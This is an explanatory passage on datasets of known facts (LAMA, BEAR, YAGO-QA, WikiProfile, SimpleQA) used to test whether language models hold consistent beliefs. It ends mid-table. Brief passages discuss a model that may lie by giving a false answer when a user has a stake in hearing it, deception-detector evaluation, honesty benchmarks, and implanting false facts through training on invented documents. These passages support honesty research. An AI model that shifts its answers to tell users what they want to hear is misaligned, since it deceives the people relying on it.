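# Datasets of known facts for testing whether language models hold consistent beliefs

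## What it means for a language model to believe a fact

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Judging whether such a program lies, has changed its mind or contradicts itself requires knowing what it believes. Researchers therefore assemble factual questions, mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata (a free database of facts), and keep those that a particular model answers correctly and consistently. In this work, a fact is a proposition with one checkable answer, such as "Oslo is the capital of Norway". An item is one question together with its reference answer and, if it is multiple-choice, its options, of which the wrong ones are called distractors.

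Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, in that order. The model answers Canberra nine times. The researcher then moves Sydney to the top of the list and Canberra to the bottom, asks another ten times, and gets Sydney six times and Canberra four. A person who answered like this would seem unsure or careless. Whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital depends on how it produces answers and on what one means by belief.

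### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, where each position takes in information from earlier positions. From the last list it computes a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training first adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in existing text, and then to favour responses that raters prefer. The first stage does not directly train the model to represent the truth.

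A sample is one answer drawn from the model to one prompt. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If option *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> divided by the sum of the same expression over all options. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the model favors the most probable option. The invented figures below show this for the Australian item, assuming for simplicity that the model only gives answers on the list.

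| Option | First order, *T* = 0.5 | First order, *T* = 1 | First order, *T* = 2 | Sydney first, Canberra last, *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 99.3% | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| Sydney | 0.6% | 7% | 18% | 55% |
| Melbourne | 0.05% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Perth | 0.01% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Here it gives Canberra every time with the first list and Sydney every time with the second, so a researcher who used only one list would see no inconsistency. The answer rate is the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt at fixed settings, and researchers estimate it from repeated samples. For Canberra, it ranges from 65% to 99.3% across the first three columns because the temperature changes, although the model itself is the same. An answer rate is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature. The fall from 90%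 to 40% happens at a single temperature, when only the order of the options changes. This is an example of prompt dependence, which is a change in the answer rate when wording, option order, format or context changes but the fact asked about does not.

### Truth, ability, steadiness and reliance

Canberra is the capital of Australia regardless of what a model outputs. Saying that a model can produce this answer is a weak claim, because at temperature 1 the same model can also answer Perth about once in a hundred samples. A model produces the answer steadily if it does so at a high rate, even when the answer options are shuffled. Even then, it might not rely on the fact in other tasks. For example, a model that answers Canberra in every quiz could still respond to a request to plan a visit to the Australian parliament with an itinerary for Sydney.

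The word "knowledge" blurs these distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the traditional analysis treats knowledge as justified true belief. In a dataset, the label "known fact" means only that a particular model passes a stated rule on that fact. Another model or a stricter rule may give a different result. In the example above, Canberra would pass a rule that requires nine correct answers in ten with a fixed list, but fail one that requires the same answer under every order.

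Consistency, which is agreement among a model's answers whether or not they are correct, also differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the reference answers. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is fully consistent and always wrong. Two models can also be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each answers 100 true-or-false items. One gets the same 70 right on every run, while the other has a 70% chance of being right on each item, independently each time. Both average 70% accuracy. If every item is asked twice, the first model repeats its answer on all 100, while the second does so on about 58 (49 where it is right twice and 9 where it is wrong twice). A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank them equally, but only the first model gives a researcher a usable list of known facts.

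For the purposes of these experiments, a language model believes a fact if it tends to give and use the same answer across the situations that a study specifies. Most of the disagreement is about which situations should count.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Many philosophers hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply this view to language models, largely for practical reasons. If a person can choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, their choice suggests which they think is more likely. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, and can start each conversation from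 the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

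*Accuracy* requires that the tags be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, and tags that were mostly wrong without hurting performance would explain nothing. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. However, other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. For example, the labels "true", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" apply to nearly the same sentences about capitals. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts, but the probes' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

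*Coherence* covers logic, probability and wording. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method of measurement should also work on compound sentences. A tester can check much of this without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is certainly even or odd. Coherence alone therefore proves little, because an internal tag that means "most Westerners believe it" can pass these tests about as well as one that means "it is true". When reordering the Australian item changes a model's answer, the internal tag may still be coherent. A model that favours whatever comes first in a list could represent Canberra as the capital throughout and still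 output Sydney.

*Uniformity* requires one method of reading the tag to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement as useful, because without it nobody could identify a model's beliefs in a field where the right answers are unknown. They concede some weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark, whose experiments they cite, found that the internal pattern separating true from false sometimes differs between positively worded statements about cities and negated ones.

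The last condition, *use*, is that the model uses the tag to determine what it writes. One can test this by switching the tag for "Paris is in France" from true to false inside the model, asking whether the statement is true, and checking whether the probability of "True" drops. It is harder to say in general how a belief should affect behaviour, because a model that aimed to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as one that aimed to inform, but its output would be quite different.

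Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief also requires stability over time. A standard model retains nothing between conversations, but new text within a conversation can change its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to require some beliefs to stay stable when such text is added.

### Belief as a prediction of behaviour

Interpretationists do not require evidence about a system's inner workings. They hold that a system has a belief if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this position mainly to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, and gives the example of a woman who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. Her belief that a hurricane may be coming shows how these acts are connected, which a description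 of her body as a physical object would not.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt this view for language models but describe a difficulty in applying it. An observer can often infer any one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. Observers can usually guess an animal's desires, but it is unclear what desires a model has, if any. In ordinary conversation a model's only actions are its utterances, so an observer has very little evidence to reason from.

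Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put the interpretationist idea to a statistical test. They took 500 cases from each of three fields: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For every case they asked for 16 outputs at temperature 1. Three were estimates of probability and 13 were decisions, for instance whether to vote the player out or to accept a bet at stated odds. They then assumed a single hidden number per case, *z*, between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j* they fitted

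log-odds of "yes" = α<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> · log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β<sub>*j*</sub> > 0,

so that a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. Having inferred *z* from some of the outputs, they predicted the others.

For highly capable models, a single number ranked outcomes correctly around 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This would not be possible if the models' outputs had no common basis. In the best models, asking once, directly, for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were much harder to predict. They also changed their threshold for saying yes when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability cut-off, an effect largely absent in the strongest model. These were all uncertain judgments, and the results may differ for settled facts, such as the name of a capital city.

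Stronger models came closer to acting on a threshold, nearly always answering "yes" when their confidence was above it and "no" when it was below. So a model that answers "Canberra" 90% of the time could lean only modestly towards that answer, rather than being 90% confident in it. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason in writing before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to one case came from which line of reasoning the model sampled. Ten samples from a model that reasons first may therefore reflect several different opinions.

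### The sceptical view

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the word "belief" does not suit language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that terms such as "knows" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. He argued that a bare model only predicts sequences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have, although readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the text. If they are right, the outputs "Canberra" and "Sydney" do not contradict each other, because neither asserts anything.

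A milder comparison likens models to photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information without creating any. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even a model's novel text could inherit its meaning from human writing, but they also raise a separate difficulty for the comparison. The comparison does show a limit of repeated questioning, because a library whose atlases all list Canberra as Australia's capital would give the same answer every time, yet nobody supposes that the library believes it.

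Herrmann and Levinstein answer the argument from prediction by distinguishing what training rewards from how the system achieves it. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people track the truth in at least some domains as a by-product. Goldstein and Levinstein address the related objection that models merely memorise. If representing a fact means carrying information about it, a memorised answer counts as representing it, and the objection holds only if representation also requires reasoning.

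They worry more about instability. A slight change in a question can change a model's behaviour, which they call potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to it. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the underlying goals may be stable and the model may not always say what it believes, in which case the shifting answers are evidence of lying. Neither reply is much use to an experimenter who has no independent way to identify the model's beliefs, because a switch from Canberra to Sydney would fit both replies and, equally well, the sceptic's view that the model never had a belief.

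Most experiments that rely on known facts can proceed without settling the dispute, because they require only a stable pattern in how a model answers questions about a fact and uses it. Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

### Why experiments need known facts

A lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes. If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney because it learned the wrong answer in training, it is mistaken. If it answers Canberra in every neutral setting and Sydney only when a user has a stake in hearing it, it may be lying. The output is the same in both cases, so an honesty test such as the MASK benchmark has to establish what the model believes before it can judge the statement. Smith and colleagues add that researchers often infer a belief in one context and assume that it persists in another,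 although a prompt can change the belief itself.

Studies of persuasion also need a baseline, and a high answer rate may be a poor one. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that equally supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than its belief about Paris. To measure a claim's stability, they take the other propositions the model does not reject and calculate the share that, when assumed true, leave its support for the claim above a threshold. They compared beliefs of equal strength across 12 models and three subject areas. The less stable beliefs moved further on average under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. A persuasion study that chose its facts by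 strength alone could easily credit an argument for a change that happened because the belief was fragile.

Some researchers edit a model's knowledge by changing its parameters so that it gives a new answer. They have to show that the model held the old answer before the edit and that its knowledge of unrelated facts did not change. Others implant false facts by training a model further on invented documents. Smith and colleagues point out that this training sometimes fails, especially with implausible facts, so researchers need to check for an implanted belief with the same methods they use for any other belief.

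These uses require questions with settled answers, which explains the preference for questions about capitals and birthplaces. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore rule out sentences such as "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", though they admit that people would very much like to know what a model thinks about such questions.

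## How questions are built from Wikipedia and Wikidata

Researchers usually either fill a sentence template with a fact from Wikidata or have a language model read part of a Wikipedia article and write a question about it. Templates take little effort and produce uniformly worded questions, but they work only for facts that fit Wikidata's structured format. Wikipedia articles contain many more kinds of fact, but the questions written from them need far more checking.

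### Filling templates from a database

Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A short program can use a template like "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to turn every triple with that relation into a sentence. Leaving out the object makes the sentence a test item.

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), established this method. At the time, leading models such as Google's BERT filled gaps in sentences instead of continuing them. The tester removes one word from a sentence and records how highly the model ranks the correct word among all the words in a fixed vocabulary. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) lists 34,039 facts from 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA, 5,527 facts about people's births and deaths, and 305 questions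 that the LAMA team rewrote by hand from a reading-comprehension dataset. LAMA also has a section on common sense.

Many of these items would mislead anyone studying beliefs. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the items that ask which continent a place belongs to. Random draws from Wikidata include many tiny islands, such as Umber Island, that hardly anyone writes about. A model that always answered Antarctica would score 72% on the continent items and be perfectly consistent, without knowing anything about the islands.

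Other items have several correct answers but accept only one. LAMA accepts Poland as the country that borders Germany and counts Denmark as an error, so a model that alternated between the two would look unreliable even though both answers are correct. Answers must also be single tokens, and models divide words differently. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, splits 88% of the names of 194 UN member countries into several tokens, so those countries can't be used as answers. Sometimes the subject's name reveals the answer, as in an item about who makes the Apple Watch. *BERT-kNN* (2020) describes an early remedy, a subset called LAMA-UHN from which Poerner and colleagues had removed easily guessed facts.

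CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for experiments on editing a model's knowledge, pairs the true object of each triple with a false one. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, the pair might be Paris and New York. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) turned CounterFact triples into questions and kept only those that the model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted the answer. They could then put the false object into the prompt and study the conflict between the prompt and the model's original answer.

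PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, records how many views each subject's Wikipedia page receives. It includes questions about the occupations of George Rankin, whose page has 142 views, and Edgar Allan Poe, whose page has 287,843. Because the question templates identify the subject only by name, it can be unclear who or what a question is about. For example, the reference answer to "What is Paris's occupation?" is "actor". Some questions also have several correct answers. For Poe, journalist, playwright and poet are all accepted, so a model could give a different answer in each of three samples and be right every time.

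### BEAR: one true sentence among many

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik designed BEAR to avoid LAMA's problems. They began with the 234 relations in KAMEL, a 2022 dataset that also uses Wikidata. Two of the researchers reviewed the list independently, and together they cut it to 78 relations. They dropped *residence* because people move, *made from material* because Wikidata often names only an object's main components, and *country* because it connects nations with things as different as ships and websites.

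The questions were built from triples in a copy of Wikidata made on January 3, 2022, leaving out subjects whose names revealed the answer. GPT-4 helped identify objects of the wrong kind, such as the job title "president" in a relation where the other answers were named people. The full set has 40,916 items. A smaller version, called BEAR, takes less time to run. It excludes anything whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, and has 7,731 items on 60 relations.

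Each relation has a fixed list of possible answers. In 46 relations, many subjects can share an answer, and the lists average about 23 answers. The other 14 relations are one-to-one, with up to 60 answers each. Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains little by always choosing the same one. Random guessing scores 4.7% overall.

To test a model, the researcher writes one complete sentence for each possible answer and computes how likely the model finds it. For a model that predicts the next token, this is the sum

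log P(sentence) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log P(token<sub>*t*</sub> | all earlier tokens).

The option whose sentence has the highest total is the model's answer. Wiland and colleagues give the example of Uganda's capital, with four options. The last column below rescales their figures to add up to 100%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses this rescaling to measure a model's confidence.

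| Sentence ends with | Log-likelihood | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% |

Answers can now be of any length. Every extra token in a long name lowers the sum, but only slightly if the token is easy to predict. Once a model has processed "Bandar Seri", for example, the rest of the name is almost certain. Wiland and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens, which tended to work worse because easy final tokens inflate the average for long words.

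BEAR scores sentences without sampling answers or listing options in the prompt. A model gives the same sentence the same score every time, so BEAR can show which answer the model favours without the noise of repeated questioning. This also means that running an item twice doesn't test how stable the model's answer is, and any variation must come from changing the sentence. BEAR has three templates per relation, and Kissling and colleagues added two more. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold for their best models.

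Wiland and colleagues checked whether the new selection of facts mattered by scoring LAMA and BEAR the same way on the relations both datasets include, and found that BEAR was harder. One version of BERT did very well on LAMA's items about manufacturers and much worse on BEAR's, which suggests that it had often relied on the product's name to answer LAMA's items.

### YAGO-QA: cleaning the database first

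A careful choice of relations does not help if the triples are wrong. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that preliminary experiments found many problems in Wikidata. For example, Wikidata lists "independent politician" as a political party that a politician belongs to, so a model that correctly left this out of its answer would lose marks.

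YAGO-QA is built from YAGO, a curated part of Wikidata with logical constraints. Domain and range constraints limit the kinds of subject and object a relation can connect. For example, requiring the object of *member of party* to be a party removes the entry for independent politicians. Functional and cardinality constraints limit how many objects a relation can have for each subject, so a person cannot have two birthplaces. Together, these constraints remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples.

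For each of 50 relations, El Hamdani and colleagues sampled 400 subjects, or at least 200 where YAGO had fewer than 400. They used only entities with a Wikipedia page and left out dates and postal codes. They also required every fact to appear in Wikidata, in case YAGO was out of date. This check catches old entries but does little to catch other errors, because YAGO takes its facts from Wikidata.

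The set has 19,137 questions, of which 6,239 have more than one correct answer. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of the teams Lionel Messi has played for. A model that names Barcelona in one sample and Inter Miami in the next has not contradicted itself. This doesn't matter to the researchers, who are measuring how much a model knows and give credit for partial lists. The 12,898 questions with a single answer are better for testing whether a model's beliefs are stable.

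### Writing questions from articles: WikiProfile

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) wanted to include facts that would be hard to express as triples, such as the fact that hypothermia left Erika Nordby, a Canadian from Edmonton, without a heartbeat for two hours. Their dataset, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each. They built it mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using fifteen prompts that they had refined on about 100 documents and facts outside the final dataset.

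The team sampled the opening sections of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, kept those with at least 50 words and recorded how often people visited each page between February 2023 and June 2025. Gemini sorted the pages into nine topics. It also marked up to eight entities (such as people, places, dates and works of art) in each text, then chose up to three of them that could serve as answers.

A suitable answer had to be predictable from the text before it, but only to someone who knew the fact. The prompt for checking this includes a passage about Garfield, the cartoon cat, which stops after mentioning his love of lasagna and something else. The passage is unsuitable because the missing word could be pizza, naps or sleep. "South Africa" is unsuitable straight after "Johannesburg" because anyone could guess it. Answers that might change over time were also unsuitable.

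The team then used Gemini to check each candidate three more times. Two checks tested whether the text allowed only one completion, one with the answer in the prompt and one without it. The third was for difficulty and stability over time. About 36% of the candidates passed, and the team reduced these to 5,000 while balancing topics and answer types.

Gemini then wrote two questions from the article's sentence. The *direct* question asks for the entity that comes later in the sentence, and the *reverse* question asks for the earlier one. Gemini drafted each question close to the article's wording, made the expected type of answer clear and removed unnecessary hints. It also rephrased both questions in a more conversational style.

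Gemini then answered every version of the question using Google Search, and another prompt rejected a version if its answer listed several possibilities, varied with the interpretation or contained a request for clarification. If any version failed, the whole fact was removed. The approximate figures in the middle of the table below are calculated from the percentages that Calderon and colleagues report for each step.

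| Stage | Facts left |
|---|---|
| Gemini selects candidate answers | 33,709 |
| Three further checks | 12,031 |
| Balancing of topics and answer types | 5,000 |
| Direct question made specific | 4,955 |
| Direct question passes the search filter | about 4,430 |
| Reverse question written and refined | about 4,180 |
| Direct and reverse questions checked as a pair | about 2,860 |
| Reverse question passes the search filter | about 2,490 |
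| Rephrased and in-context questions pass the search filter | 2,357 |
| Very long questions and short passages removed | about 2,200 |
| Hand check | 2,150 |

The top figure is puzzling, since three candidates from each of 10,000 pages would make at most 30,000. The rest of the sequence is consistent.

Checking each direct question together with its reverse removed more facts than any other step after the first 5,000. This check rejected pairs that did not match, answers that would change and questions that revealed their own answers, such as one whose answer, National Flag of Canada Day, mostly repeated the question. Gemini had already dropped some facts that could not be reversed. For example, Cumulus Media owns the radio station WWWQ, but it also owns many others, so asking which station it owns has no single answer. WikiProfile is therefore weighted towards facts that connect two distinctive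 things, whereas most relations in BEAR allow many subjects to share one object.

The search filter's published prompt includes the question and the search-based answer, but not the reference answer. The filter can therefore detect ambiguity, but it would pass a question even if the search result clearly contradicted Wikipedia.

Much of the remaining quality control was done by hand. The team tested four strong models, with and without written reasoning, and flagged the 237 facts where all of them failed at least one of the ten questions. People read these facts and removed 43 as low quality. The team then examined 50 facts on which three of the four models had answered wrongly and found 3 errors. With so small a sample, the error rate in this harder group could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 16%. The check was also much better at finding questions that are too hard or wrong than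 questions that are too easy. If Wikipedia contained a mistake and the models had learned it, they would all agree with the reference answer and the check would not flag the fact.

### One fact from article to finished item

Calderon and colleagues show all ten questions for a fact about Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to the opening of its Wikipedia article, the band formed in Glasgow in 1985. Three of its founders, guitarist James Grant, drummer Stuart Kerr and keyboardist Paul McGeechan, had belonged to an earlier band, Friends Again. The fourth was bassist Bobby Paterson. Paterson's name is suitable for these questions because the text before it shows that a bassist comes next, and only one person fits.

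| Question type | What the model has to do (wording shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue the article where it stops after "bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| In context | Read the same passage, then name the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct, conversational | The same, about "the three guys from Friends Again" | Bobby Paterson |
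| Reverse | Name the band that Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again | Love and Money |
| Reverse, conversational | The same in everyday language | Love and Money |

The last four rows also have multiple-choice versions, which brings the total to ten. The first two test whether the model has stored the fact at all, by giving it a passage similar to one it probably saw in training.

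Each question needs a single correct answer that will not change over time. "Who formed Love and Money?" has four correct answers, and adding "bassist" leaves one. The question asks about the founding of the band because that is a past event, whereas the answer to "Who plays bass in Love and Money?" could change with the line-up. Questions about changing numbers, such as the median household income in the United States or a company's sales, need to specify a year, such as 2018.

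Gemini's instructions include other repairs. "Who produced the film *Isi & Ossi*?" suggests a person, but the reference answer is Netflix, so "Who" becomes "Which company". Another repair removes the words "defending champion" from a question about the team that played Detroit in the 1966 Stanley Cup Finals, because they would help a model that could identify the previous year's winner.

Reverse questions often need an extra detail because several answers may fit. Many films can premiere at the same festival, and Calderon and colleagues use two films from the 18th Rome Film Festival as examples. Adding the director's name to the question shows which one is meant. But too much detail changes what the question tests. If the question also described the comic strip that one of the films is based on, a model could answer without knowing anything about the festival.

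The multiple-choice version of the direct question offers Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. All four are people, as the instructions require. But the question is about the person who joined three former members of Friends Again, and Grant and Kerr were two of those three. A model that can identify the members of Friends Again can rule out both and guess between the other two.

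The reverse item has a more obvious flaw. One of its four options is Friends Again, which already appears in the question as the founders' previous band. Another Glasgow band from the 1980s, such as Hipsway, would be a better distractor. The repaired item would read "Which band did the bassist Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?", with the options Love and Money, Hipsway, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue.

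### What makes a good distractor

A distractor must be a wrong answer that a model can't rule out without knowing the fact. Gemini's instructions for WikiProfile require every option to match the answer in type and level of detail. They suggest using other names from the article, things with similar names, or popular associations. For the Battle of Hastings, for example, a good choice is the Battle of Stamford Bridge, which took place in the same year.

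A distractor of the right type can still be obviously wrong. Wikidata lists Vestal Virgin as an occupation, so a program that picks occupations at random can offer it as an alternative for a twentieth-century politician. Distractors that are very close to the right answer may also be correct. For example, "poet" is a plausible wrong occupation for many novelists, but some of them also wrote poetry, which gives the question two correct answers.

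BEAR takes its distractors from the correct answers to other items in the same relation. For example, Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, is a distractor for the capital of Uganda. Nobody has to invent wrong answers, and no option stands out as a more typical correct answer than the others. However, many distractors are easy to reject. A model that knows only that Kampala is in Africa can rule out Buenos Aires, Thimphu and Bandar Seri Begawan.

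The number of options matters even more when researchers look for consistent answers. A model that picks a random option for each fact and then always repeats it would be consistently right on about 540 of WikiProfile's 2,150 facts, assuming one four-option item per fact. On BEAR, it would be right on only about 360 of 7,731 items. Repeating the questions cannot reveal this guessing because the answers never change, but using longer option lists or questions without options can.

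Kissling and colleagues varied the number of answer options, using the BEAR relations that have 60 possible answers. With few options, models tended to be much more confident than their accuracy justified. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, adding wrong options lowered confidence faster than accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the two. The benefit was weaker in larger models and levelled off after 15 to 20 options. When Kissling and colleagues cut BEAR to five options, the gap was about as large as on another dataset that always offers four.

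### Which facts to include

BEAR and YAGO-QA favour well-known subjects because a model is more likely to have learned about them. BEAR does this with a page-view limit, and Wiland and colleagues also preferred subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages. WikiProfile has no such limit and records page views, so researchers can compare famous and obscure subjects within one dataset. Calderon and colleagues found that models had much more trouble recalling facts from rarely visited pages, even when they had stored those facts.

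A dataset needs both famous and obscure facts, because most models would seem more consistent than they are if tested only on famous facts, and would know few of the obscure ones. Page views are only a rough guide to how well known a fact is, since millions of people may read about a singer without noticing who played bass on the first album.

Dataset builders need to handle names as carefully as facts, because the same answer can be written in several ways. If a model answers "PSG" once and "Paris Saint-Germain" the next time, a program that compares strings would count the answers as inconsistent, even though they name the same club. Approximate matching can make things worse by scoring a wrong answer above a correct one. El Hamdani and colleagues consider a question about who owns a Paris Metro station, for which the reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)".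 The wrong answer "Paris" resembles this string more closely than the correct "RATP Group" does.

PopQA deals with the problem by accepting listed aliases, or alternative names, as correct. El Hamdani and colleagues instead gave every entity one standard name, usually the title of its Wikipedia page, and allowed models to produce only names from a list of candidates. Llama-3.1-70B's score on YAGO-QA rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. They attribute the rise to correct answers that strict matching had missed. Some of it may instead have come from limiting the candidates to objects of the relation in question, which stopped the model from giving an answer of the wrong kind.

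Even well-chosen facts can go out of date. BEAR uses Wikidata as it stood in January 2022. An item about heads of government from that copy would list Joe Biden for the United States, and a model trained on later text would be marked wrong for correctly naming a later president. Leaving out relations that change, as Wiland and colleagues did with *residence*, is safer than updating them, especially for studies that compare models trained in different years. If a study has to include a changing fact, the question can state the year.

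The models have usually seen these facts in training, and a test of beliefs depends on this, because a model that had never encountered the capital of Uganda could have no belief about it. In a test of reasoning, such exposure would be a serious flaw, since a model that has seen a mathematics problem with its solution may be able to recite the answer without solving it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2021) questions BERT with Wikipedia-based parts of LAMA because BERT was trained on Wikipedia, and Kissling and colleagues likewise expect models in this kind of test to have seen the facts. Researchers who want unfamiliar facts have to seek them out. For *BERT-kNN*, the team collected triples from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's release.

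LAMA, BEAR and YAGO-QA are all public, so a model may have learned questions and their reference answers from the datasets themselves. It could then repeat an answer whenever the question has its original wording, but fail to use the fact anywhere else. Rewording the questions helps to distinguish memorized answers from facts the model can use more generally, and an automated process like WikiProfile's can write new questions from articles that earlier datasets never used.

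## Checking that the questions and answers are correct

Any large set of questions contains some whose reference answers are wrong. In an ordinary test, these questions lower a good model's score by a few points. They are a bigger problem in a study of beliefs, because a model that consistently answers one of them correctly appears to hold a firm false belief.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, 30 of which (3%) have the wrong reference answer, and a model gives the true answer in every sample. The model scores 97%. If a researcher looks for stable false beliefs by listing the items on which the model contradicts the reference answer every time, the list will contain only the 30 dataset errors. A second model that really holds 30 false beliefs would appear to hold about 60. Asking each question more often makes this worse, because it removes items on which a model's answers vary and leaves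 those with wrong reference answers.

Researchers who want only known facts can keep the questions for which a model consistently gives the reference answer. This removes most questions whose reference answer is wrong, because the model gives the true answer instead. The errors that remain are those the model has also learned. In a later study of persuasion, a good argument might correct one of these errors, and the researcher would record that the model had been misled.

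### How OpenAI checked SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. One annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched, the second annotator thought the answer was indisputable and would not change, and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. As in WikiProfile, questions also had to make the expected type of answer clear.

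A third annotator then answered 1,000 questions chosen at random. A grader, which is a language model that judges whether a free-text answer matches the reference answer, marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The annotator answered incompletely | 7 |
| The annotator contradicted their own source | 6 |
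| The question or reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The last row gives an error rate of about 3%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 4%, or roughly 85 to 175 questions in the full set. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as those that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. On others, reputable websites disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Still others had more than one correct answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

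Like WikiProfile's checks, this check would miss a mistake in Wikipedia that everyone had relied on. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed about three quarters of the original set, mostly for reasons other than errors.

| Step | Questions left | Removed | Reason |
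|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 4,326 | – | – |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | 1,231 | Repetition |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 224 | Repetition |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 207 | Repetition |
| Respect publishers' choices | 1,855 | 809 | Publisher preference |
| Even out topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 637 | Balance |
| Reconcile sources for non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 101 | Error or ambiguity |
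| Reconcile sources for numeric answers | 1,073 | 44 | Error or ambiguity |
| Give numbers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 0 | Grading |
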